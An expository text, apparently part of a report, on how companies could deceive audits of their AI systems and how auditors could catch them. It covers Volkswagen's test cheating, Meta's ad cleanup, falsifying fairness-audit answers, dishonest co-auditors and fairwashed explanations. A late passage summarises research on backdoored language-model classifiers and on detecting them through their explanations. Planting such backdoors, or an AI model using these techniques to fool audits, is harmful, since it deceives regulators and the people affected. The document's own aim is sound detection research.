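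Provenance is a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. A bank can sign a statement digitally, using a secret key to calculate a code from the file's contents. Anyone can test the code with a matching public key, and the test fails if even one digit in the file has changed. A valid signature shows that the bank issued the statement in that form, but not that the applicant has much money, since they may have borrowed the balance for a week. The signature can't be checked on a printout or photograph of the statement. Until most banks sign their statements, a reviewer can't treat a missing signature as suspicious.

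Some AI companies instead label the images their models generate. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standardised record of a file's origin, to images from GPT-4o. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* notes that reading the label requires a special tool and that users may be able to remove it. A label is strong evidence that AI made an image, but a missing label doesn't show that the image is genuine, because forgers have every reason to avoid labels. Signatures on genuine documents are a more promising approach, because honest issuers have no reason to avoid them.

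Comparing identifying numbers within and between documents is the easiest of these checks, and the only one that worked in the loan study. Software that did this systematically could have found mismatches affecting up to 101 of the 132 files. It would also wrongly flag honest applicants who have several accounts, have recently moved, or have banks that hide different digits of an account number. Ren and colleagues had no genuine packages, so they could not measure how often that would happen. Matching numbers also do not prove that documents are authentic, since the 31 files without a mismatch were forgeries too.

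All of these checks except this comparison depend on a source that the suspected deceiver doesn't control. A lender can use the applicant's bank, but an AI company's auditor may have no such source.

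## How could a company mislead an audit of its AI, and how could it be caught?

A company that knows when someone is testing its product can make the product behave well during the test and differently the rest of the time. The best-documented case is Volkswagen, which sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised official emissions tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), the people responsible had realised that they could not design an engine that would both meet US nitrogen oxide limits and sell well enough. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it kept emissions within the limits. On the road, it reduced the emissions controls, and the cars emitted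 up to 40 times the permitted amount.

Laboratory tests could not expose Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars passed them. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some Volkswagen cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations attributing the difference to innocent mechanical problems. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (California Air Resources Board, 2015) describes how the company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

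A less clear-cut case is Meta's removal of scam advertisements that Japanese regulators would find when they searched its Ad Library. Carrier Management (2025), which republished the full Reuters report, describes internal documents showing that Meta feared Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. According to the documents, the deletions were meant to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end of the effort, staff had gone four days without finding a scam advertisement. Japan did not impose the requirement, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries.

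A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did remove real scams. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. If the company deletes only those 500, the searches will find no scams, even though 95 per cent of them are still running.

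Volkswagen changed how its product behaved during the test, and Meta cleaned up the part of its product that the test would examine. Both could do this because they could recognise the test. Providers of AI systems often can too. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators currently require auditors to notify a platform before an audit.

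### How few answers does a provider have to change?

Consider again a bank whose loan-approval model favours one group of applicants. Let *p*₁ be the share of applicants from the favoured group whom the model approves in the audit, and *p*₀ the share from the other group. The demographic parity gap is

*D* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

and the model passes if the size of the gap, |*D*|, is no greater than an agreed tolerance *ε*. Suppose the auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each group. The model approves 120 from the favoured group (60 per cent) and 104 from the other (52 per cent), so *D* is 0.08. If the tolerance is 0.07, the bank fails by one percentage point.

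The bank could pass by giving the auditor a few false answers while its customers get the same decisions as before. Godinot and colleagues worked out the smallest number of false answers it would need. Changing one answer affects the approval rate of only one group, and in a group of *n* people it moves that rate by 1/*n*. A single change therefore has the most effect in the smaller group. If that group has *s* members, no change can reduce the gap by more than 1/*s*. To remove the excess, the bank has to change at least

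*m* ≥ (|*D*| − *ε*) × *s*

answers, rounded up to a whole number. In the example this is 0.01 × 200, or two. If the bank reports two rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group as approved, that group's rate rises to 53 per cent and the gap falls to exactly 7 points.

If the smaller group had only 40 of the 400 applications, one false answer would be enough, because it would move that group's rate by 2.5 points. A longer audit doesn't solve the problem. With 4,000 balanced questions, the bank would have to change 20 answers, which is still only one in 200. A larger excess takes more changes to hide. In the original audit, an excess of 20 points would take 40.

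The auditor needs information beyond the 400 answers to catch the bank, because an honest bank with a genuine 7-point gap could have returned the same answers.

### Canary queries

One source is the canary query, whose true answer the auditor already knows. Suppose the auditor includes *k* canaries among *n* questions and the provider falsifies *m* answers. Let *q* be the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from the other questions. Godinot and colleagues put the chance that at least one canary comes back altered at

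1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

Each canary has a chance of *qm*/*n* of exposing the provider, so (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k* is the chance that none of them does.

With 20 canaries that the bank can't recognise (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 9.5 per cent chance of detecting falsification if two of 400 answers are false, and about an 88 per cent chance if 40 are. If the bank can recognise half of the canaries, the 88 per cent falls to 64 per cent. Canaries are therefore much more likely to expose a provider that falsifies many answers than one that narrowly misses the standard and needs to falsify only a few.

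Adding more canaries improves detection only slowly. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of two false answers, the auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance, and would then have little need for the bank's cooperation.

What a mismatch shows also depends on how the auditor learned the answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest querying the provider's public service or paying people to label the questions. A mismatch with the public service is direct evidence that the audit answers differ from those ordinary users get, while a mismatch with human labels may only mean that the model made a mistake. Querying the public service is easy for a comment filter that anyone can use, but much harder for a loan model that only processes real applications.

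### Hiding the questions

The bank gets away with two changes because it knows which 400 answers count. Godinot and colleagues propose hiding those questions among many others, in four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code calculated from the table. If the provider alters the table later, the auditor can tell.
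3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random, adds a few canaries, and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

Private information retrieval lets an auditor get an answer from the provider's table without revealing which answer it wants. The auditor writes a list of numbers, with a 1 in the position of the answer it wants and 0 everywhere else, and encrypts the list. The provider can do calculations on the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. It multiplies each answer in the table by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. Every unwanted answer is multiplied by zero, so when the auditor decrypts the sum, only the wanted answer is left. The provider does the same work whichever answer the auditor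 wants. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 questions, which protects the provider's trade secrets.

The bank has to decide how many of the 2,000 answers to falsify without knowing which ones the auditor will read. The table shows its options, assuming that half of the candidates and half of the sample come from each group, and that the auditor has 20 canaries the bank can't recognise. The chances of passing come from a standard approximation for random samples and don't account for the canaries.

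| Audit | Answers the bank falsifies | Chance that the measured gap is within the tolerance | Chance that a canary exposes the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 known questions | 2 of 400 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 400 questions hidden among 2,000 | None | About 40% | 0% |
| 400 questions hidden among 2,000 | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 9.5% |
| 400 questions hidden among 2,000 | 45 of 2,000 | About 80% | 37% |
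| 400 questions hidden among 2,000 | 80 of 2,000 | About 90% | 56% |

A bank that knows the questions can be sure of passing at little risk, but hiding them forces it to choose between a good chance of passing and a good chance of avoiding detection by the canaries. Even when the questions are hidden, a bank that falsifies nothing passes about 40 per cent of the time, because a random sample of 400 is too small to measure a one-point excess reliably.

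Godinot and colleagues prove a theorem about how many changes are enough. For a provider to pass with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it suffices to falsify

(|*D*| − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *s*)) × *S*

answers, where *D* is now the gap in the whole candidate set, *s* is the size of the smaller group in the sample and *S* its size in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. This number is much larger than the two changes above, and the paper concludes that hiding the questions forces a provider to falsify far more. The theorem supports only part of that conclusion. It gives a number that is sufficient, but a provider might manage with fewer. The margin is also very cautious. For a 95 per cent chance of passing with 200 people in each group, it comes to 21 points, so the theorem would require the bank to bring its gap to 21 points below a tolerance of 7,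 which is impossible.

The paper's seven experiments have the same difficulty. They use data on credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech, and simulate a provider that wants to hide half of its gap, with an 80 per cent target for passing. The table shows, for four of the experiments, how often an auditor with 50 canaries would catch the provider.

| Data | Groups compared by | True gap | Caught with known questions | Caught with hidden questions |
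|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 16.4 points | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Reoffending | Gender | 14.8 points | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card defaults | Gender | 2.8 points | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech | Language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Judging by the sample sizes, the safety margin is larger than the tolerance in all seven experiments. In such cases, Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider closes the gap entirely. That doubles the share of answers it falsifies, which explains most of the improvement. A provider willing to accept an 80 per cent chance of passing could make fewer changes. For reoffending and race, the same sampling approximation suggests that about 94 would be enough, compared with the 156 in the paper. The auditor would then catch the provider about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than with known questions. Hiding the questions helps most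 when the provider has a small excess to conceal, as in the bank example, because the uncertainty about the sample is then large compared with the excess.

The hate speech result shows that a company needs fewer false answers to hide a gap between two groups when one group is small. The smaller group supplied about 8 per cent of the texts, so seven false answers among 18,225 were enough to hide half of the gap.

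The method retrieves answers quickly. Fetching one answer from a 128-kibibyte table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a thousandth of a second. With an 8-gibibyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and about 2.4 mebibytes of data. These times exclude preparation and running the model on every candidate, which could take longer than the retrieval if the model is big.

A provider knows what is in the candidate set, so it can still falsify answers across all of it. Meta did something comparable when it built lists of search terms for each country that were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". The candidate set also has to resemble the system's real users, or the provider could treat it fairly and everyone else unfairly. An audit could avoid a shared list by running the model on encrypted questions, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive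 for most purposes at present. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can also tie a provider to its answers, but they require more cooperation from the provider or trust in a chip manufacturer.

### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor who doesn't know a model's original answers may still know how a competent model should answer most of the questions. For example, a regulator examining a social media company's moderation filter could collect posts that any reasonable filter would allow. If the filter appears to treat two groups equally but blocks an implausible number of those posts, the company may have changed the filter's answers to make its treatment of the groups look equal.

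Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turned this idea into a test. The auditor uses prior knowledge to define a set of plausible models, such as all models with an error rate below some threshold on the auditor's own labelled data. To pass, the provider's answers must be consistent with a model that is both fair and plausible.

The provider must not know the auditor's prior. If it does, it can look for answers that are both fair and plausible. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know before asking anything that every plausible model was unfair, and the audit would be pointless. The auditor therefore can't rely on a public dataset for its prior, however good the dataset is. A provider that doesn't know the prior can only guess, so its best approach is to change as few of its real answers as possible and hope that the result still looks competent.

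A company may have plenty of room to falsify its model's answers during an audit, because unaltered models also make mistakes. Suppose a filter gets 40 of 400 questions wrong, and the auditor becomes suspicious only if it gets more than 60 wrong. The company can then add 20 errors without raising suspicion. If the audit has 200 questions about each of two groups, changing 20 answers can hide a 10-percentage-point gap in how the filter treats the two groups.

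Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict from census data whether people in Minnesota had jobs, and to recognise features in photographs of celebrities. Simulated providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups before the test caught the deception. The researchers then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions. For detecting smiles, the difference a provider could hide fell towards zero. In the other three settings, providers could still hide some unfairness however large the audit became. Good models rarely disagree about who is smiling, so the auditor can set a strict threshold for that task. They disagree more about who has a job, so an auditor who used a strict threshold there would accuse honest companies.

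The test also depends on the auditor's data. If the correct answers are positive equally often for both groups, the auditor already expects a fair set of answers and has no chance of detecting the manipulation. Prior knowledge helps most when these rates differ between the groups, because equalising the answers then introduces errors.

### What if one of the auditors is working for the provider?

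All of these methods rely on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) is about audits in which several organisations take part and some are secretly on the provider's side. Organisations have good reason to team up because each one, such as a hospital testing a medical model or an employer testing a hiring model, usually has too few realistic questions to represent the whole population. Privacy law may prevent them from sharing the questions, but they can share how many they asked about each group and how many positive answers they received. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between groups as one large audit.

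Nobody else can check the counts, because nobody else sees the questions. In one experiment, a language model that labelled online comments as toxic flagged 43.6 per cent of comments mentioning Muslims and 20.8 per cent of those mentioning Christians, a gap of 22.8 points. When 20 honest auditors and two dishonest ones each reported once, the two dishonest auditors brought the estimated gap within the 5-point tolerance.

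Throwing out unusual reports works badly as a defence because the auditors serve different populations, and an honest clinic with unusual patients can look as odd as a liar. Biswas and colleagues instead have auditors report in many rounds and compare each one with its own past reports. An honest auditor draws its questions at random from a fixed collection, so its figures should vary only by chance. The dishonest auditors in the experiments kept adjusting their numbers to cancel out the honest ones, which made their reports inconsistent. If a new report is *S* standard deviations away from what an auditor's history predicts, the other auditors multiply the report's weight by 1/(1 + *S*)². *S* is capped at 8, at which point a report counts for about 1 per cent of its normal weight.

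The researchers tested this on a model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, using 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones. The table shows how often an unfair model passed the audit.

| Method of combining the reports | Unfair model passed |
|---|---|
| Adding up all counts | 97% |
| Averaging after dropping extreme reports | 41% |
| Taking the median | 24% |
| Comparing each auditor with its own past | 3% |

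These figures average over three degrees of unfairness. For the model closest to the tolerance, the new method failed 9 per cent of the time, rising to 20 per cent with 19 dishonest auditors. Without any defence, a single dishonest auditor was always enough for that model to pass the audit.

A dishonest auditor who told the same lie in every round would look consistent. Biswas and colleagues reply that such an auditor could not respond to the honest reports. That is a disadvantage, but the attackers in their experiments all adjusted their numbers, so the results do not show how well the defence handles one that repeats the same lie. They also assume that dishonest auditors do not coordinate with each other and that the provider can't tell the auditors' questions from ordinary traffic. The second assumption excludes cases like Volkswagen and Meta, which could recognise the test, so the defence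 addresses dishonest auditors, and other methods are needed when the provider can recognise a test.

### Passing the audit and changing the model afterwards

A provider can answer every question truthfully and still mislead people about the system they will use, by replacing the model after it passes. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much worse the replacement could be if it had to give the same answers as before to the questions in the audit. Let *N* be the number of decisions that a provider could reverse to widen the gap: rejections in the favoured group and approvals in the other. If the auditor can check *B* decisions and the larger group has *S* members, the provider can always widen the gap by at least

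(*N* − *B*) / *S*

as long as *N* is larger than *B*. When the groups are the same size, the best possible choice of questions holds the provider to exactly this amount.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves 60 per cent of the first and 52 per cent of the second. It could widen the gap by reversing the 400 rejections in the first group and the 520 approvals in the second, so *N* is 920. Even if the auditor picks the most useful 400 decisions to check, the bank can reverse the other 520 and widen the gap from 8 to 60 percentage points.

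A real bank is unlikely to do that. The calculation assumes a provider that wants to discriminate as much as possible and a model flexible enough to change any decision independently. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary types of model, the gap widened by less than the formula predicts for such a provider. Still, a single audit covers only the decisions it checked, on the day it checked them. Later spot checks, or canaries sent to the public service throughout the year, can reveal that the model has been replaced, which a certificate can't.

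More access helps with some of these problems. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that edits a model's internal parameters by hand. An auditor who can only ask questions would miss this, but one who has the training data and code would see the changes. It is much harder to catch a developer that trains many models, picks the one that suits its purpose and says nothing about the others, because the code and data for the chosen model are genuine and running them again produces the same model. The paper proposes that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, so that an auditor with access to the code and data can check whether they followed the plan.

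### Fraud or an innocent difference?

Several studies have found that the data companies give outsiders differ from what users experience. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a data-sharing programme in which Meta gave researchers inconsistent data. They also mention a study of Facebook's effect on political polarisation that drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the research. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) cites researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

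These cases show that an official interface can be an unreliable indicator of how the live service behaves. None of them proves that a company meant to deceive anyone, and none involves a provider falsifying an AI model's answers in an official audit. Such falsification would be difficult to detect while auditors rely on answers supplied by the provider, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The Volkswagen case shows that a large company will sometimes risk cheating on an official test when honest compliance is expensive.

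Test and live systems can also differ for innocent reasons. The audit interface may run an older version of the model, leave out personalisation or a safety filter, or format questions differently. Even the same language model can give different answers to the same question by chance.

An auditor can compare the company's official answers with a second source that the company can't tailor to the audit, such as the service that ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measure how many mismatches an honest company would produce. For instance, the auditor may have to guess users' gender from their names, which was right 94.2 per cent of the time in one experiment on census data about income. At that accuracy, 127 comparisons would produce about seven mismatches if the company were honest and about 19 if it had falsified a tenth of the answers,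 because most of the false answers would add to the ordinary errors. In the experiment, 127 comparisons in a total budget of 750 queries gave a 70 per cent chance of detecting manipulation.

The company must have no say in what counts as a normal number of mismatches. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company with such a say can claim enough ordinary error to cover its false answers. Volkswagen tried something similar when it blamed technical faults for the difference between its cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves, so they could check each explanation against measurements that Volkswagen didn't control. The later settlement required Volkswagen to test vehicles in use with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

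Auditors can also look at the direction of the mismatches. Chance errors should sometimes help the disadvantaged group and sometimes hurt it. If each direction is equally likely, the probability that ten mismatches all make the model look fairer is about one in 1,000. However, a one-sided pattern could also come from an audit interface that runs a newer and fairer version of the model. An auditor could test this by asking which version each system was running, then putting the same questions to the newer version under an ordinary user's account.

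Even a large, one-sided mismatch doesn't prove intent. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore recommend judging separately whether a system is unfair and whether the audit interface misrepresents it, since the two call for different legal responses. An auditor who can only question a system lacks the internal evidence available in other cases. To show that Volkswagen acted deliberately, investigators had the software, which was designed to recognise tests only so that it could behave differently during them, and an account of the meetings at which managers encouraged its concealment. Reuters had Meta's internal memos.

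## Do a model's explanations help an auditor?

An auditor learns little about a model from a single yes-or-no answer. If the provider also gives a reason for each decision, the auditor should learn more from each query and need fewer queries. Explanations often mislead ordinary users, but an auditor can collect many and compare them with the model's decisions.

### Finding out which features a model uses

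In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations could reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Their auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing only that feature sometimes changes the decision. For example, a lender's model may have no data on race but still use postcodes, which can act as a proxy for it. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, chooses the queries, and receives a decision and an explanation for each. Yadav and colleagues assume that both are truthful.

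Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If the postcode changes the decision in 1 per cent of pairs, the auditor needs 299 random pairs, or 598 queries, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such pair.

A counterfactual explanation describes the most similar application that would have received the opposite decision. With a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the auditor needs only one. Suppose a bank calculates

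*score* = 2 × *income* − 2 × *debt* + *neighbourhood rating*

with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves scores of 14 or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $30,000 and a rating of 3 scores 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, so the bank refuses the loan. The nearest application that it would approve has an income of $60,000, debts of $10,000 and a rating of 4, which gives 12 − 2 + 4 = 14.

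The three changes are +2, −2 and +1, in proportion to the weights. This always happens with a linear model, because the smallest change that gets the application approved alters each feature in proportion to its effect on the score. If the rating had no weight, changing it would make the application less similar to the original without raising the score, so the nearest approved application would still have a rating of 3. The auditor can therefore tell from one explanation that the bank uses the neighbourhood rating, but not whether that use is unfair.

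Anchor explanations are less dependable. An anchor is a rule that covers a group of similar applications, such as "the model rejects any applicant with an income below $50,000, debts above $20,000 and a rating below 8". This rule is true of the example bank, so the auditor learns the decisions on all those applications without submitting them.

But a true rule can also be useless. If the auditor already knows that a higher income helps, and the model has refused someone who earns $40,000, a rule that it would also refuse similar people who earn less adds nothing. Yadav and colleagues show that in the worst case, the number of queries with anchors grows roughly in proportion to

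*d* × log(1/*ε*)

where *d* is the number of features and *ε* is the precision the auditor needs. The auditor could learn the whole model without explanations in about as many queries. More typical anchors did help in their experiments. On American census data about income, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights.

They also studied decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple tests. The explanation lists the tests the tree applied to one person. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but on average it explored much less.

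| Data | Feature under audit | Maximum depth of tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Gender | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income | Gender | 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card defaults | Sex | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card defaults | Sex | 15 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 15 | 2 | 9 |

### When the provider may be lying

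A provider with something to hide has a reason to give false explanations. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced that term for making an unfair model look fair. Using real data on incomes and criminal reoffending, they showed that a company can produce explanations that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look considerably fairer than the model. They also warned that laws requiring explanations left a loophole by not specifying what made one valid.

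Close agreement between an explanation and a model's decisions is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is honest. In the earlier example, the bank's 8-point gap between two groups came entirely from 16 of 400 decisions. An explanation could match the other 96 per cent of decisions and show no gap.

In Yadav and colleagues' set-up, an auditor cannot detect a provider that answers every question with a model other than the one being audited, so they suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the questions instead. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can test the explanations against the decisions.

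Testing a model's explanations can take more queries than the explanations save. To measure how often an anchor's rule is right to within 1 percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs about 18,400 applications under a standard statistical bound. With random pairs, the auditor would need about 600 queries to find a feature that matters in 1 per cent of cases. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor should ignore anchors and use random pairs when the provider is likely to lie.

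Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, because the auditor can submit the suggested application and see whether the model approves it. This doesn't show whether the model would also approve a nearer one. In the linear example, the bank would also approve an income of $62,500 and debts of $7,500 with the rating still at 3. That application is only slightly further away, at a distance of 3.18 instead of 3. If the bank presented it as the nearest, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the rating didn't matter.

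For a linear model, the auditor can easily remedy this by resubmitting that application with a rating of 2. Its score falls to 13 and the bank refuses it, which is direct evidence that the rating matters. An auditor can thus use even an untrustworthy explanation to decide what to test, as long as the decisions are genuine. For more complicated models, checking that no closer application would be approved can require an impractical amount of computing.

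### Why comparing explanations is so hard

Customers who can't check a model's explanations individually might be able to do so by pooling thousands of them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many explanations a group of users or an outside auditor would need for such a check. The group or auditor has the model's decision and explanation for each person in a random sample, but can't see inside the model or choose whom to ask about.

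An explanation in this framework is a region around one person and a simple rule that supposedly describes the model's decisions there. A bank might tell an applicant that it refuses people with incomes between $30,000 and $50,000 and debts between $20,000 and $40,000. To test the rule, the auditor finds other people in the sample who are in the region and checks whether the bank's decisions about them match it. If the sample has 50 such people and the bank approved 10 of them, the rule was wrong 20 per cent of the time.

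Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this error rate the local loss. The auditor chooses the highest acceptable rate, *γ*, and estimates the share of the population whose explanations have a local loss of *γ* or more. An explanation that fails this consistency check doesn't describe the model, but one that passes can still mislead in other ways.

The number of people the auditor needs depends mainly on how much of the population each region covers. The locality of a set of explanations, *λ*, is the share covered by the smallest region. A provider can easily look accurate with very small regions. A region that contains only the applicant always gives a perfect score, because the rule repeats the decision.

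They prove that an auditor can get the wrong result at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

*c*₀ / (*ε* × *λ*^(1 − *c*₁*ε*))

where *ε* is the larger of the auditor's two margins of error and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small margins, the required sample is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*λ*. They also describe an auditing method for which a sample of about

1/*ε*₂² + 1/(*λγ*²*ε*₁²)

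is enough, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here *ε*₁ is the margin on the acceptable error rate and *ε*₂ the margin on the final estimate. This also grows in proportion to 1/*λ*, so the size of the regions really is what makes auditing easy or hard.

Regions shrink quickly as the number of features rises. If each region covers half of the population on every feature, and the features are independent, a region defined by two features contains a quarter of the population. Each additional feature halves that share, so the auditor needs twice as many people to find 50 inside one region.

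| Number of features | Share of people inside a region | Sample needed to find about 50 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 51,200 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | 52 million |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.1 billion | 54 billion |

Features in real data are usually related, which slows this shrinkage. A provider could also use larger regions, but a simple rule would then often be wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with an example in which people are spread over three nested spheres. The model gives one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite on the middle one. A rule with a straight boundary fits these curved groups only in a tiny patch. For a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong at least a sixth of the time or its region covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of dimensions.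 With 20 dimensions, this is less than one person in a billion.

An explanation of this kind covers a region that is unlikely to contain anyone else whose decision could contradict it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users therefore can't tell whether a company has made its explanations up. They see an auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward.

That conclusion is convincing for images and other data with many dimensions, but the theorem describes only a worst case, in which some model and set of explanations will defeat any given auditing method. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few columns. Their framework also leaves out SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each feature contributed to a decision, because SHAP doesn't specify a region or a rule.

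### How both results can be true

An auditor can save queries by relying on a model's explanations only if something else makes them trustworthy. Yadav and colleagues assume that explanations are true and calculate how much an auditor can learn from them. Under that assumption, one counterfactual can be enough to tell whether a linear model uses a feature. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg allow for false explanations and calculate how much data an auditor needs to detect them. They find that even a billion explanations may not be enough to show that a provider is honest.

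Auditing is also much easier for an auditor who can invent applications, because they don't have to wait for people to turn up in a tiny region. With about 740 realistic applications from inside one region, the auditor could estimate the error of that region's rule to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however small the region is. This works only if the provider answers honestly and the auditor knows what realistic applicants in that region look like. The hardness result is therefore most discouraging for customers, journalists and campaign groups, who can only compare the decisions and explanations that people have already received.

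Even an honest explanation may not help an auditor. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied correctly calculated explanations from cooperative providers in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the original decision alone left possible.

Suppose the auditor knows only that a model is a decision tree, with no limit on its size. After the auditor sees it refuse one applicant and gets a SHAP explanation, the model could still make any combination of decisions about any finite list of other applicants. A large enough tree can match the explanation by treating a tiny part of the population differently, and do anything elsewhere. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the tree can match any finite number of them the same way. If the auditor knows that the tree has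 at most, say, ten levels, the explanation becomes informative, because the tree has limited room for special cases.

An exact counterfactual is informative even for very complicated models. If the nearest approval is three units away, the model must refuse every application closer than that. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a nearby approval without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so an auditor can be sure only about that one application. Similarly, an anchor is informative for trees of any size if its rule has no exceptions, but not otherwise. *XAudit*'s results are consistent with this, since its calculations use exact counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions.

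The proofs use a strict standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. An explanation that falls short could still be good evidence in practice. The proofs also cover only data in tables, not text. Still, they give explanation researchers a clear task. Along with each explanation, providers could report how complicated the model is or how quickly its decisions can change, but someone would have to verify that information too.

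*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses dishonesty with cryptographic proofs that a provider used the same fixed model for every customer and calculated its explanations correctly using an agreed method. A correctly calculated explanation may still be uninformative.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) are more critical. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, they reviewed more than 300 publications and concluded that explanation methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable" of certifying that it applies the same reasoning to every group. Their main argument uses a hypothetical model that behaves fairly on the auditor's questions and unfairly on everyone else's. A provider can deceive an auditor this way only if it can recognise the audit, as Volkswagen could.

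Their survey also misdescribes some of the papers it covers. It credits Aïvodji and colleagues with a theoretical analysis of which models a company can fairwash, but their 2019 paper consists of a definition, an algorithm and experiments. It also describes a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues in three incompatible ways: as proof that no method of a certain type can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, as specific attacks that fall short of such a proof, and as proof that most methods can tell them apart.

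### Explanations from language models

Language models can write their own explanations, which gives auditors something new to test. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines models that sort texts into categories and summarise their reasons. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model give an answer the attacker has chosen. In the paper's tests, the trigger often changed the answer, but the text did not support the model's summary of its reasons. This mismatch was a strong warning sign of a backdoor after a single query, across two models, five tasks and four types of attack.

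None of those attacks was adapted to evade the check. When attackers also disguised the explanation, further checks recovered only part of the warning signal. The experiments provide strong evidence about whether an explanation has a basis in the text and partial evidence about whether that text supports the answer. Whether the stated reason caused the answer is still an open problem. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates", a description that also fits the counterfactuals in the linear example.

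An auditor can test whether part of the input caused a model's answer by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to models that rate how much each factor influenced their answer. It examines when truthful ratings remain the best strategy if the ratings affect what the auditor checks. An auditor who tests only highly rated factors would miss any important factor that the model had rated low. Testing some low-rated factors at random could catch these, but it would take more queries.

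Auditors also have to decide what counts as a faithful explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, found that the same explanation can be faithful by one existing criterion and unfaithful by another. The criteria differ in how they interpret the explanation's claim, which comparisons they treat as relevant, and how they combine the results. For example, "Income mattered most" could be true of a bank's applicants on average but false of the applicant who received that explanation. If the auditor doesn't choose a criterion in advance, the provider can pick whichever one its explanations meet.

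### What can a right to an explanation achieve?

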